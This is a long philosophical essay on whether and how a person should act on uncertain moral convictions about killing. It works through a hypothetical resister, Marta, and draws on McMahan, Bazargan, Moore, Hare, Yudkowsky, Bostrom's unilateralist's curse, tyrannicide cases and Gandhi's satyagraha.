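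A difficulty with his principle is that it uses the killer's own confidence, however stupid her reasons, as long as she is sincere and sane. If the officer were innocent, Marta would wrong him less by killing him after talking herself into being 99% sure than after judging the same evidence properly and being 80% sure. That is uncomfortable because it rewards overconfidence. But Lazar suggests in *Duty and Doubt* that what a person may do depends on the probabilities she would have after doing as much research as morality demands. If that is right, Marta's overconfidence might make the wrong a little smaller without making the killing permissible.

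### Armed rescue and the risks of taking part in war

Bazargan (2014), in *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War*, imagines a country, U, that is attacking civilians in another country, D, which can't defend itself. Your country could stop the attacks only by invading U and overthrowing its government. The invasion itself would kill few civilians. But once it succeeded, what was left of U's army would kill its own people to stop them cooperating with the invaders, and it would kill more of them than U would have killed in D.

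If your country had stayed out, it would have left D's civilians to die. Whether it should have invaded depends partly on how responsible it is for the deaths U's army caused in response. Bazargan thinks those deaths count against the invasion, though less than the deaths your own soldiers cause. On his view, the invasion could still have been wrong if U's army killed too many people. But a government has to decide before it invades, when it can only guess how many people U's army will kill.

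Cases like this lead some philosophers to contingent pacifism, the view that war could in principle be justified but in practice almost never is. Bazargan compares it to the usual attitude to terrorism: there may be very rare situations in which a terrorist act would be permissible, but no country should keep a Department of Terrorism in case one arises. Contingent pacifists mostly argue that modern wars kill too many innocent people for the good they do.

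Larry May, a contingent pacifist, also appeals to the moral risk of taking part in war. As McMahan presents the argument, there is always some chance that a war has no just cause, however good the reasons for thinking it just. If it has none, everyone on the other side is innocent, including the soldiers. A soldier therefore risks killing innocent people even when he hits only the people he aims at. McMahan grants that this strengthens the case for pacifism, but he thinks the risk can be small compared with the risk of leaving innocent people to be killed, as it is for someone who sees a murder in progress.

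Someone who sees an attack may usually be right about who is attacking whom. But in every war at least one side is wrong to fight, and soldiers on both sides mostly believe in their cause, so a soldier's confidence is much weaker evidence that the cause is just.

Some pacifists argue that even soldiers who fight in an unjust war are innocent because of their ignorance, so killing them is about as bad as killing civilians. McMahan agrees that soldiers rarely have the facts, that governments lie to them, and that few know much about the ethics of war. But he points out that they know they are going to kill strangers, and that many people have fought in unjust wars they thought were just, which should make them question their own war. Hardly any German soldiers refused to take part in the invasion of Poland. Many Americans thought the Vietnam War was wrong but went anyway, although they could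 have gone to Canada or to prison instead.

McMahan also argues that a person can be liable to be killed without being to blame. Suppose a villain will shoot a man unless he kills you, and you can survive only by killing the man first. Few people would blame him for giving in, but McMahan thinks you may still kill him, because he chose to kill you when he could have let himself be killed. Bazargan takes a similar view of soldiers, who know that fighting is morally risky. If they take that risk and their war turns out to be unjust, the people they attack are allowed to kill them. By the same reasoning, if the officer is innocent, his colleagues are allowed to shoot Marta to save him, however carefully she has thought about it.

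### One life against a hundred

Pacifists who rely on the number of innocent people killed need a very strong rule against killing. Suppose they say that nobody may kill one innocent person even to save a hundred. According to Bazargan, McMahan argues that it would then also be wrong to impose a 1% risk of death on one innocent person to save another person's life. Both the harm and the benefit are a hundredth of what they were in the first case, so the balance between them should be the same.

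McMahan thinks a rule this strict would forbid too much. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians and children when they go to the cinema, and he knows of no contingent pacifist who thinks driving is wrong. The risk is much smaller than in war, but the purpose is also much less important. He argues that if saving many people from murder can't justify risking innocent lives, then going to the cinema certainly can't.

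Bazargan replies that the argument assumes the benefit needed to justify a risk must rise in proportion to the risk. Perhaps an act with a 50% risk of killing someone has to prevent more than ten times as much harm as an act with a 5% risk. Suppose the number of lives a person must save is 1,000 times the square of the risk. To kill someone for certain, she would have to save 1,000 people, so killing one to save a hundred would be wrong. But for a 1% risk the figure is 1,000 × 0.01², or a tenth of a life, so she could impose that risk for a one-in-ten chance of saving somebody. A pacifist with this view could forbid the killing and still allow driving.

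This is enough to answer the argument as Bazargan states it, but it creates a problem for the pacifist later. McMahan points out that soldiers who fire from a distance usually don't know they will kill civilians. Each attack may carry only a small risk, although some deaths may be practically certain over a whole operation. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of killing one civilian and a 10% chance of saving one. The formula permits every attack. Together, the attacks will kill about ten civilians and save about a hundred. But if the army were certain to kill those ten, the formula would require it to save 10,000.

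A pacifist can answer that governments should judge the war as a whole, since they know when they start it that civilians will die. This seems right, but it raises the same difficulty as the two skiers, because the formula doesn't determine whether to count the risks of each choice separately or together. Lazar treats this as an open problem for ethics in general, since a series of choices can carry quite different risks from each choice alone.

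Bazargan doubts that the rule against killing is strong enough to forbid nearly all wars. He thinks McMahan's argument fails to refute a rule that strong, but he also thinks pacifists haven't given a good reason to accept one.

### Governments that are often wrong

Bazargan prefers a version of contingent pacifism on which plenty of wars might be just, but people can't reliably tell which ones are. Governments too often judge that an unjust war is just, and unjust wars are devastating. On this view, governments should therefore adopt a strong presumption against going to war, even though it will sometimes stop them from fighting a just one.

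The presumption against a government's next war is fairly weak if the government hasn't made this mistake in recent history. If it has culpably misjudged or lied about its wars, and has done little to stop it happening again, people have little reason to believe it the next time. Suppose that fighting a just war is worth 10 and fighting an unjust one is worth −20. A government should then fight only if the chance that its war is just is above two thirds. If its past claims were right 90% of the time, its claim that a new war is just might be reason enough to fight, but not if they were right half the time.

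Other evidence can outweigh a government's bad record. Stopping a neighbouring country's genocide against yours is a just cause whatever mistakes your government has made before, but those mistakes may be a reason to doubt that the genocide is happening, especially if the government has falsely accused other countries of genocide. Bazargan thinks people may still support the war if they can check the facts through reliable sources independent of the government.

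Secrecy makes this harder. Lazar describes a talented soldier who knows that he would probably save some of his friends if he joined them at war, but who can't estimate the chance that the war is unjust because the public has no access to the information. Lazar notes that many people would give somewhat more weight to what the soldier knows clearly, which favours going. But a government could then recruit soldiers more easily by keeping its reasons secret, and on Bazargan's view, deceiving people should make it harder for a government to justify a war.

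Bazargan accepts that a presumption against war leaves some people to be massacred. But he argues that nobody can choose to fight only just wars, because nobody can identify them reliably enough. The choice is between fighting a mix of just and unjust wars and fighting almost none, and he thinks the mix would make things worse overall. Even if it made things slightly better, he would keep the presumption, because it is worse to commit a great evil than to allow a similar one. He would give it up if keeping it made things much worse.

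He offers no figures for this comparison, and they would be very hard to produce. Judging a government's record requires deciding which of its past wars were unjust, and people disagree about that for many of the same reasons that they disagree about the next one. The record he describes also includes only one kind of mistake, fighting unjust wars. A government that stood by during a massacre it could easily have stopped would still have a clean record. Counting both kinds of mistake would be fairer, and it might show that some governments are too slow to fight.

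Bazargan's argument still seems better than the argument from the number of deaths. It doesn't depend on killing being a hundred times as bad as letting die, so McMahan's objection about small risks doesn't affect it. It also applies to groups smaller than states. If Marta's group was wrong to shoot the deserter, there should be a stronger presumption against its next killing. Testimony from a freed prisoner with no connection to the group would do more to overcome that presumption than another meeting of the members.

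### Killing and letting die when both may be wrong

Suppose Marta thinks that killing the officer and sparing him are equally likely to be wrong, with one innocent life at stake either way. If killing is worse than letting die, she should spare him. McMahan notes that pacifists and their opponents in just war theory both accept that killing is worse, though they disagree about how much. Consequentialists usually think killing is no worse in itself, so this reason for sparing him is also open to doubt.

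Say she has a credence of 0.7 that killing is five times as bad as letting die, and 0.3 that they are equally bad. If letting someone die counts as 1 on both views, killing counts as (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 1) = 3.8, so it is 3.8 times as bad. But she could just as well count killing as 1 on both views. Letting die then counts as (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.44, which makes killing only about 2.3 times as bad. As with other moral views, nothing in either view determines which scale she should use.

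She should spare him on either scale if everything else is equal. Her doubt about the distinction would cancel it completely only if she also gave some credence to the view that letting die is worse than killing. But the distinction can't outweigh very strong evidence. If sparing him would do no harm if he is not liable, she has to be about 79% sure that he is liable on one scale, and 69% on the other, before she kills him. Her original credence of 0.86 was high enough, but it fell to about 0.48 after Ana disagreed with her, which is too low on either scale.

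How much worse killing is than letting die may depend on another disputed distinction, between intending a death and only foreseeing it. Most people think a terrorist may not kill ten innocent people to save fifty. McMahan explains this partly by saying that it is especially wrong to intend their deaths. That could still allow a soldier to cause some civilian deaths as a side effect of saving many more people. Philosophers who think intentions don't matter in this way could instead explain the judgment about the terrorist by saying that killing is so much worse than letting die that nobody may kill ten people even to save five hundred. But that would also forbid what the soldier does, and it leads to contingent pacifism.

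Some of them, such as Jonathan Bennett and Judith Jarvis Thomson, have accepted the opposite conclusion, writing that bombing civilians to terrorise an enemy might be permissible in some circumstances. Thomson later argued, in effect, that the difference between killing and letting die is greater than she had thought, which McMahan says brings her close to contingent pacifism. McMahan thinks the arguments against the importance of intention fail. Anyone less sure of this than he is should also be less sure that contingent pacifism is wrong.

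Governments may have less right to rely on the distinction than individuals do. Sunstein and Vermeule argued that a state responsible for protecting people can't excuse itself by saying it only failed to act. This is plausible when a government's own citizens are being murdered, but a government may not have the same responsibility for people in a country it has never governed, such as D.

Ignorance also affects the two duties differently. Lazar points out that a phone call from you could save somebody who will otherwise die in the next five minutes, but you have no duty to make it because you can't know whom to ring. If you kill someone by accident, though, he thinks you have wronged that person even if you had no way of knowing, although you may be fully excused. This supports holding back when it is unclear whether anyone is in danger. It helps Marta less, because she knows there is a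 prisoner in the cell, though she may be unsure about the officer.

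## Should one refuse to kill even when the argument for it seems sound?

Suppose Marta has checked the evidence, listened to her opponents and weighed the risks on both sides, and still concludes that she should kill the officer. She might refuse anyway, reasoning that people who reach this conclusion are so often wrong that they do better to follow a firm rule against killing. Kant condemned his inquisitor for acting without certainty, but this proposal requires only that the rule be more reliable than the judgement of the person who wants to break it.

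### Why Moore would never make an exception

The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) gives the classic argument for such a rule in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. His defence of it is surprising, because he thought that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. But knowing which act that is would require comparing the effects of every alternative throughout the future, which nobody can do. He thought the most anyone can show is that some kinds of act usually turn out better than others in the near future.

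Moore thought people could show this about refraining from murder. Where murder is common, people have to protect themselves, which takes time they could put to better use. This is bad on any common view of what makes life good, because people need some security to pursue anything else.

Moore granted that breaking the rule against killing must sometimes be best, but he held that "we can never know which those cases are" and that no one could be justified in assuming his own case is one of them. A person knows too little about the effects of his act for his judgement to outweigh the general probability that such acts are wrong. He is also usually biased by wanting something he would gain from breaking the rule. Even if he is right, other people will copy the killing without noticing the special circumstances that justified it, and he will find it easier to approve of killing next time. Moore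 even thought it best to punish someone who had rightly broken a good rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* calls this a very conservative position, since Moore wanted people to follow the rule even when the evidence for breaking it seemed compelling. "Never" does seem too strong. A woman who sees a man about to shoot a child knows a good deal about what will happen if she does nothing. But Moore's argument doesn't need the word "never". Without it, the question is whether people go wrong more often by following the rule or by trusting their own judgment, and the answer may differ between kinds of cases.

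### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) tried to explain when people should follow rules and when they should think for themselves. In what he calls critical thinking, a person considers every feature of a situation and looks for a judgement she could accept no matter which of the people involved she was. In intuitive thinking, she relies on fairly simple principles learned from her upbringing and experience.

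Hare imagines an archangel who knows everything, has no human weaknesses, and so needs only critical thinking. He also imagines a "prole" who can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone is a bit like both, so people have to know themselves well enough to judge how far they can trust themselves to think like an archangel. Under stress they have little time to think, and they easily "cook" their reasoning to suit their own interests.

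People should therefore choose their principles in advance, based on how well they work in likely cases. Hare compares this to wearing a seat belt. If seat belts make injury less likely in 95% of severe collisions and more likely in 5%, it makes sense to always wear one, even though one can imagine a crash in which it would trap the driver. Likewise, a philosopher can't refute a rule against killing just by inventing a case in which it has terrible results.

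Unlike Moore, Hare thinks people may sometimes override these principles. In the film *The Cruel Sea*, a naval commander can attack a submarine only by dropping depth charges among shipwrecked sailors, and if he doesn't, the submarine will escape and sink more ships. He drops them and is in anguish about it. Hare says we would think worse of him if he weren't. On this view, it is good that a well brought up person finds it hard to kill even when she is convinced that she should.

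It is less clear that Hare's view would restrain Marta. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, he thought people need critical thinking when their principles conflict or the case is highly unusual. Marta's principle against killing conflicts with her principle of protecting prisoners, so she would have to go back to judging the case for herself. McDonough (1992) objects in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposed. This is a particular problem for a rule against killing, because people who consider killing on moral grounds always think another principle requires it. The rule can restrain Marta only if she decides beforehand how much it should count in such a conflict.

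### When the conclusion is evidence of a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, put more weight on bias than Moore or Hare did. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that people evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for everyone's benefit. Rebels think they are better than the corrupt rulers they overthrow, and then power corrupts them too. If he is right, people will find noble reasons for seizing power or killing a rival whether or not those reasons are good. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He concludes that people should refuse to murder even when it seems to be for the good of their tribe, because a tribe whose members refuse will be better off.

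This is still an argument about consequences. Yudkowsky doesn't think it is wrong in itself to kill one person to save five. He considers replying that no human could be sure enough of the facts in such examples, but calls this a dodge, since people sometimes do have to choose.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, published six days later, Yudkowsky adds that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. He also responds to the objection that Marta could allow for her known bias and kill the officer if the argument still seemed sound. He replies that the bias may affect the correction too, since Marta's hatred of torturers could make her underestimate how much it has influenced her. He thinks people should settle whether they are wiser than their rules before they are tempted to break them.

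This explains why a person might need a rule rather than just a warning to be careful. But it supports a rule against killing only if people are biased towards killing. Yudkowsky accepts that creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerated how much their self-interested acts harmed others, would need the opposite rule. Some people are biased against intervening because they might get hurt. A man who lives next to the prison and decides that violence is always wrong may also be using a moral principle to justify doing what suits him. Still, Marta hates torturers, so she is probably biased towards killing.

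### How often would an approved killing be justified?

Even someone who is fairly good at judging whether a killing is justified can be wrong about most of the killings she approves. As a hypothetical example, suppose that killing is justified in 1 of every 1,000 cases where someone seriously considers it, and that Marta approves 95% of the justified killings and only 2% of the unjustified ones.

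In 100,000 such cases, 100 killings would be justified and 99,900 would not. Marta would approve 95 of the justified ones and 1,998 of the unjustified ones. So only 95 of the 2,093 killings she approves, or about 4.5%, would be justified.

Her approval still counts in favour of a killing, since it raises the chance that the killing is justified from 0.1% to 4.5%. But it also raises the chance that she has made a mistake from about 2% to more than 95%, so in this sense concluding that one must kill is evidence of error. Her argument may look just as convincing in the 1,998 cases where she is wrong as in the 95 where she is right.

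The result depends on the numbers, though some of them matter much more than others:

| Change to the example | Justified killings approved | Unjustified killings approved | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Marta recognises every justified killing | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| She approves only 0.1% of unjustified killings | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| An equally good, independent judge must also approve | 90 | 40 | 69% |
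| Killing is justified in 1 of 10 cases considered | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |

Getting better at recognising justified killings hardly helps Marta, because they are so rare. She has to get better at rejecting unjustified ones, or ask someone who makes different mistakes.

The share of cases in which killing is justified matters a great deal, but nobody knows it, and it depends on which cases one counts. It may be very low if Marta counts every time a member of an armed group considers killing an enemy, and high if she counts only cases in which a known torturer is about to torture someone again. The second group is more like her own case, so it seems better to use. But she might choose it because it gives the answer she wants, and she could make it even narrower by adding details that she believes but doesn't know to be true.

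In the original example, a rule against all these killings would prevent 95 justified killings as well as 1,998 unjustified ones. If each justified killing would have saved one innocent person, the rule is clearly worth having. But if each would have saved fifty, following the rule would mean letting 4,750 innocent people die. Anyone who thinks that killing is no worse than letting die should then prefer Marta's judgement to the rule, even though her judgement is usually wrong.

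### When any one of several people can act

People who plan killings often belong to groups, which can make mistakes more likely even if each member is careful. Suppose Marta's group has five members, any of whom could shoot the officer alone. Suppose too that killing him would be wrong, and that each member has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it right. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that somebody wrongly shoots him. With twenty members, that chance would be 88%.

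Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when no one is selfish or biased. It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

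If Marta is the only member who favours the killing, she should ask why the other four, who could also have done it, decided not to. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence, lower their own estimate to allow for being the most optimistic, or let the group decide while keeping their own opinions ("comply in action, defy in thought"). If Marta's group voted, the chance of at least three of the five wrongly approving would be less than 1%.

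Voting helps this much only if the members make different mistakes. If they all learned their morality from the same leader and always err together, the chance of a wrongful killing is 10% whether they vote or act alone. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among people who are able to act may leave out those who decided long ago not to act and never acquired the means. For example, Marta's neighbours who refused to join an armed group have no vote in it.

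The same problem arises when any one person can stop something good. If killing the officer were right and any member could prevent it by warning him, there would be a 41% chance that somebody wrongly warned him. Requiring unanimity therefore prevents more wrongful killings but also more justified ones.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour conformity, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought nobody should leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession about history central to its reply. But people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. After Ellsberg's leak, people could also still argue about the war and reject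 his view of it. His example is therefore weak evidence for killing when one's colleagues disagree.

### Is this rule worship?

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956) argues that it is irrational to obey a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good, and calls this "superstitious rule-worship". He imagines sailors who find their position with tables that are right 99% of the time, though a long calculation would always give the correct answer. He thinks that if a sailor does the calculation and its answer differs from the tables, it would be absurd for him to ignore the calculation.

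But Smart adds that the sailor might reasonably trust the tables if he were likely enough to make mistakes. Suppose he gets 5% of his calculations wrong, whether or not the tables are wrong. In 10,000 calculations, he would be right and the tables wrong 95 times, while he would be wrong and the tables right 495 times. When the two disagree, the tables are right about 84% of the time. So it isn't superstitious for him to follow them, even though he knows they contain errors.

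Smart's charge therefore doesn't apply to Moore's main argument, which is about people who may have miscalculated. It does apply to someone who has excellent evidence that her case is an exception and still refuses to consider it. Unlike Marta, though, the sailor can find out how often he makes mistakes, because he will eventually see land.

### Killing tyrants

Smart also describes a man who jumps in to save somebody drowning near Berchtesgaden in 1938, who turns out to be Adolf Hitler. Smart thinks that the rescue was wrong but that people should still praise the rescuer, because rescuing strangers is usually good. It is harder to defend a rule that would also have forbidden killing Hitler after he had started a war and begun murdering millions.

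Writers have defended killing tyrants since antiquity. Cicero praised the senators who stabbed Julius Caesar in 44 BC to save the Roman Republic. But the killing led to years of civil war, and Caesar's heir, Augustus, became Rome's first emperor. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in *On Kingship* that private people should not decide to kill a tyrant. He thought that wicked people are readier than good ones to take such risks, so under a rule allowing it, a people would be more likely to lose a good king than to get rid of a bad one. This is close to the calculation about Marta, since it concerns everyone who would use the permission, including those who would use it badly, such as John Wilkes Booth, who thought he was killing a tyrant when he shot Abraham Lincoln.

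Hitler's case was different because the evidence against him was what his regime had already done, not a private prediction. When Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in July 1944, Germany had already invaded much of Europe and murdered millions of Jews. It would surely be justified to kill far more than one in a thousand of the rulers who have done such things, and killing them might save an enormous number of people. Moore would have had to tell Stauffenberg not to kill Hitler, which is very hard to accept.

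The unilateralist's curse gives little reason for restraint here either. Most of the people who could get close to Hitler were loyal to him, so a vote among them would have reflected only whom he trusted. A vote that included the people he was persecuting would have gone differently. The plotters also didn't stand to gain much, since they were likely to die if they failed. But risking one's life isn't a reliable sign of good judgement, because Booth did so too.

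Even a justified attempt can kill the wrong people. In November 1939, the carpenter Georg Elser hid a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Hitler was due to speak. Hitler left early, and the bomb killed eight people, including a waitress. Stauffenberg's bomb killed four people, but Hitler survived. So even if a tyrant deserves to die, a particular plan to kill him may not be justified.

These plots are good evidence against a rule with no exceptions, but they support Marta less. The officer is one torturer among many, his superiors can replace him, and she knows about his crimes from witnesses no one else can question.

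### When the rule itself is wrong

Some German officers refused to join the plots because they had sworn personal loyalty to Hitler. Moore counted keeping promises among the rules that are useful in almost any society, so officers who followed his advice would have refused both because of the oath and because of the rule against murder. An officer who kept his oath because promise-keeping is generally useful would have followed a good rule in a case where it did great harm.

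Other rules are bad in general. Executing heretics was an accepted practice in Calvin's Geneva, so deferring to accepted practice would not have saved Servetus. Moore limited his advice to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. He thought people usually have good reason to follow even a bad custom, but he could not confidently recommend always doing so, because breaking it may help replace it with something better.

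Somebody therefore has to judge which rules are good, and that person is fallible too. But a rule is still easier to judge than a killing. Marta can think about a rule calmly, without a particular enemy in mind, and look at what happened to other people who followed it or broke it. If she adopts a rule that only forbids killing, it can never lead her to burn a heretic, though it may lead her to abandon a prisoner.

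Yudkowsky adds that people who revise their ethics nearly always make them more lenient, whereas he had to make his own stricter than those he was taught. This is only his experience, but it suggests that Marta should suspect her revisions if they always allow her to do what she already wanted.

### Can the rule have exceptions?

Yudkowsky doubts that any such rule should be absolute, and gives a wartime case that troubles him. Norwegian saboteurs boarded the ferry *Hydro* to sink it, because it was carrying heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. When the ferry's watchman discovered them, one of them, Knut Haukelid, told him they were hiding from the Gestapo, and he let them stay. Haukelid considered warning the watchman but decided it might endanger the mission, so he only thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany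 very probably wouldn't have built a bomb even if the ferry hadn't been sunk, but he still can't bring himself to criticise the sinking.

Exceptions like this can weaken the trust that made them possible. LessWrong's *ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears a murderer's confession. Murderers confess only because they expect priests to keep silent. Even if reporting this murderer seems right, priests who made an exception for murder would soon have no such confessions to report. Similarly, if Norwegians had expected saboteurs to sink ferries with their helpers on board, the next watchman might have called the police.

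A rule against killing "unless it is really necessary" would restrain almost nobody, since everyone who kills for a cause thinks the killing is necessary. An exception for catastrophes is little better, because Beza thought heresy was a catastrophe. But an exception can be useful if people can check whether it applies without first deciding whether the killing is right. Many people already accept such an exception for stopping an attack that is under way when nothing less will stop it.

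Suppose that 60% of the justified killings in the invented example meet a condition of this kind, but only 0.1% of the unjustified ones do. Suppose also that Marta is no more likely to approve a killing because it meets the condition. If she kills only when she approves and the condition is met, she will carry out 57 justified killings and about two unjustified ones. The share that are justified rises from 4.5% to about 97%, but she gives up 38 justified killings.

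Such a rule would allow Marta to shoot the officer if she found him torturing a prisoner and had no other way to stop him, but not when he was on his way home from church. That may be her only chance to reach him, and he may torture someone the next morning, so the rule might well forbid a killing that would have been right. Concern for the prisoners can justify following the rule only if she thinks that people like her would do more harm by judging such cases for themselves than by following it.

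## How can someone act on a conviction and still guard against being wrong?

If Marta lets the officer walk home from church, she still believes that somebody has to stop him. Her comrades may tell her that her doubts have made her useless, because people who keep asking whether they are wrong seldom risk prison or death. Some evidence supports them, since strong moral convictions do make people more likely to act.

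But someone can act resolutely on a belief she is unsure of. A surgeon may think an operation is only 70% likely to be the right treatment, but if she decides to operate, she shouldn't do it half-heartedly. Her doubt matters when she chooses the treatment and again if she finds something unexpected. The rest of the time, it would only make her operate less steadily. Marta could likewise be unsure that a strike is right and still stay out until it ends.

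### Commitment without certainty

The philosopher Robert Adams (1995) argues in *Moral Faith* that a moral life needs a kind of faith, which he describes as believing something that a reasonable person might be seriously tempted to doubt. Someone with such faith admits that she could be wrong and listens to opposing reasons, but she is more committed to her central moral beliefs than the evidence alone would justify. Adams thinks she would step outside the moral life if she allowed for a "10% chance that morality is a delusion" whenever she decided what to do.

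He defends this by comparing two mistakes. Someone who abandons a true moral faith, such as the belief that a struggling friend's life is worth living, loses something precious. He thinks clinging to a false one is usually a less serious moral mistake. This is a reason to be slow to abandon a moral outlook, but not to refuse to revise it, because a correct revision would improve it.

Adams seems to reject Marta's calculations, which gave some weight to every moral view. However, he doesn't ask for this kind of commitment to every moral opinion. He thinks it can be commendable to hold a view about the rights of a fetus only tentatively, but that nobody should give an open-minded hearing to an eloquent prophet who defends slavery. He has no formula for telling these cases apart, though one sign that a belief is a matter of faith is that giving it up would mean abandoning other people.

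By that test, Marta's commitment to protecting the prisoners is a matter of faith, but her opinion that she should shoot the officer is not, as long as there are other ways to help them. She can refuse to hedge on protecting the prisoners and remain very uncertain about shooting the officer. If shooting him is the only way to help, the commitment and the opinion are harder to separate. Adams himself warns that faith is "a dangerous virtue" that people can show in the service of a bad cause.

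The American philosopher William James gave a better-known defence of acting without proof in his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that people may let their feelings decide a question that evidence can't settle if both answers seem possible to them, the choice is important and they can't avoid making it. He thought people often have to answer moral questions before they have proof, and that leaving a question open is itself a decision that may be wrong. In an earlier essay, he described a climber who can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make it if he trusts himself.

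Confidence of this kind would help Marta organise a strike, because workers are more willing to walk out when they believe others will join them. But believing that the officer deserves to die does not make it true. James also thought people worried too much about being wrong, and wrote that "our errors are surely not such awfully solemn things". His case for boldness is strongest when people can survive their mistakes and correct them, as when someone is wondering whether to trust a new friend. It is terrible advice for an executioner, who cannot undo a mistaken killing.

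### Why Gandhi ruled out violence

In 1933 Mohandas Gandhi, who led India's movement for independence from Britain, was prepared to fast to death in his campaign against untouchability, the practice of treating the lowest Hindu groups as unclean. In a passage reprinted in *Satyagraha: Non-Violent Resistance* (1951), he granted that he might be "wholly wrong", but thought he should go on as long as he knew of no error and was as sure of being right as a person can be.

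This sounds like the inquisitor's attitude, except that Gandhi proposed to starve himself rather than burn someone else. He called his method satyagraha, or "holding on to truth", a name he invented in South Africa for Indians' resistance to discriminatory laws there. In a 1921 article, which appears in *Mahatma Gandhi articles on Satyagraha*, he wrote that satyagraha excludes violence because people cannot know the absolute truth and are therefore "not competent to punish".

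Gandhi argued in *Passive Resistance*, a chapter of his book *Hind Swaraj* (1909), that if a man openly breaks a law he thinks is unjust and accepts the penalty, only he suffers if he is wrong about the law. If he uses violence to make the government repeal it, other people suffer for his mistake. Gandhi thought a person should refuse to do what he has carefully judged to be wrong without waiting to be certain, even though people have often found out later that such judgements were mistaken.

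Nonviolence also leaves the opponent alive to answer. Mill thought people should act on their opinions only while others were free to refute them, and a dead opponent can't do that. In *Satyagraha: Non-Violent Resistance*, Gandhi said that what looks like truth to one person may look like error to another, so a resister should win his opponent over by patience and sympathy. According to *Ahimsa or the way of Non-violence*, a collection of his remarks, he also thought that anyone devoted to truth must confess his mistakes, whatever the consequences, and atone for them.

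Gandhi sometimes changed course. In 1922, a crowd of protesters set fire to a police station in the town of Chauri Chaura and killed more than twenty policemen. Gandhi called off his national campaign in response, but this could not undo the deaths.

Gandhi's claim that only the resister suffers for a mistake is too strong. In another collection, also called *Satyagraha*, he said that resisters must be ready to lose their families' liberty and possessions as well as their own. The claim is also weaker when a mistaken campaign succeeds, because other people have to live with the results. In 1960, white parents in New Orleans boycotted schools that had admitted black children. The boycott was a peaceful method, but it served an unjust cause and harmed the children it was meant to exclude.

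Gandhi wrote in 1921 that there can be no satyagraha in an unjust cause. This excludes the parents by definition, but it doesn't help someone find out whether her own cause is just. Varkey (2014), in *The Myth and Meaning of the Gandhian Concept of Satyagraha*, describes the resister's suffering as a test of the truth in his cause. Willingness to suffer may show that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his cause is just, because sincere people have gone to prison for very bad causes.

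### Which means leave room for correction?

Marta's choice isn't only between shooting the officer and leaving him alone. Suppose that he is innocent, and that she learns this a month after acting against him:

| What she did | Likely harm | What she can still do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly accused him | He lost his good name | Withdraw the accusation and apologise |
| Organised a strike or boycott | People lost wages and trade | End it and compensate them |
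| Broke a law openly and accepted the penalty | She went to prison | Seek release, though she can't recover the lost time |
| Burned his car | He lost his property | Pay for another |
| Wounded him | He suffered and may be disabled | Pay for treatment, which may not be enough |
| Killed him | He died | Clear his name and support his family |

Varkey takes a similar sequence for a satyagraha campaign from the political scientist Joan Bondurant. It begins with negotiation and moves through public agitation and an ultimatum to boycotts and strikes, then to refusing taxes and breaking selected laws. In the last steps, the resisters take over functions of government. They are supposed to exhaust the earlier steps before moving on, keep their demands to a minimum and continually reassess the situation. This gives the opponent several chances to show the resisters that they are wrong before they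 do something more drastic.

The order in the table isn't reliable, though. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied armies. The German occupiers retaliated by stopping food shipments to the western Netherlands, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. Burning an empty police car would have done far less harm than that strike. Even an accusation can lead to a killing if someone who believes it has a gun. Gandhi regarded sabotage as a form of violence, and it can kill people, as it did when the Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry. Marta therefore has to consider both the kind of act and its likely effects in her circumstances, including how the police will respond.

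Fasting can coerce other people, even though it seems to harm only the person who fasts. Gandhi discussed a creditor who proposed to starve at his debtor's door until the debtor paid, and called this intimidation. He advised people to resist any fast that they thought had a selfish or otherwise base purpose, even if the person fasting died. He also criticised one of his own fasts, in the princely state of Rajkot, because he had asked the British Viceroy to intervene during it. He later wrote that selfishness, anger and impatience had crept into that fast.

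A strike can seem coercive, although Gandhi insisted that non-violence converts people and never coerces them. An employer may give in because he is losing money, while still thinking that the strikers are wrong. Varkey accepts that satyagraha turns to "non-violent coercion" when argument and suffering have failed. This is not a serious problem for fallible people, because they have more reason to care whether they can undo coercion than whether they use it. If the strikers discover that they misjudged the employer, they can go back to work and he can reopen.

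### Does restraint make failure more likely?

Peaceful methods would be little use to the prisoners if such methods hardly ever worked. The best-known evidence comes from a study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) found that 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth argued that peaceful campaigns attract more people and more outside support. Soldiers and officials are also more likely to change sides when protesters aren't shooting at them.

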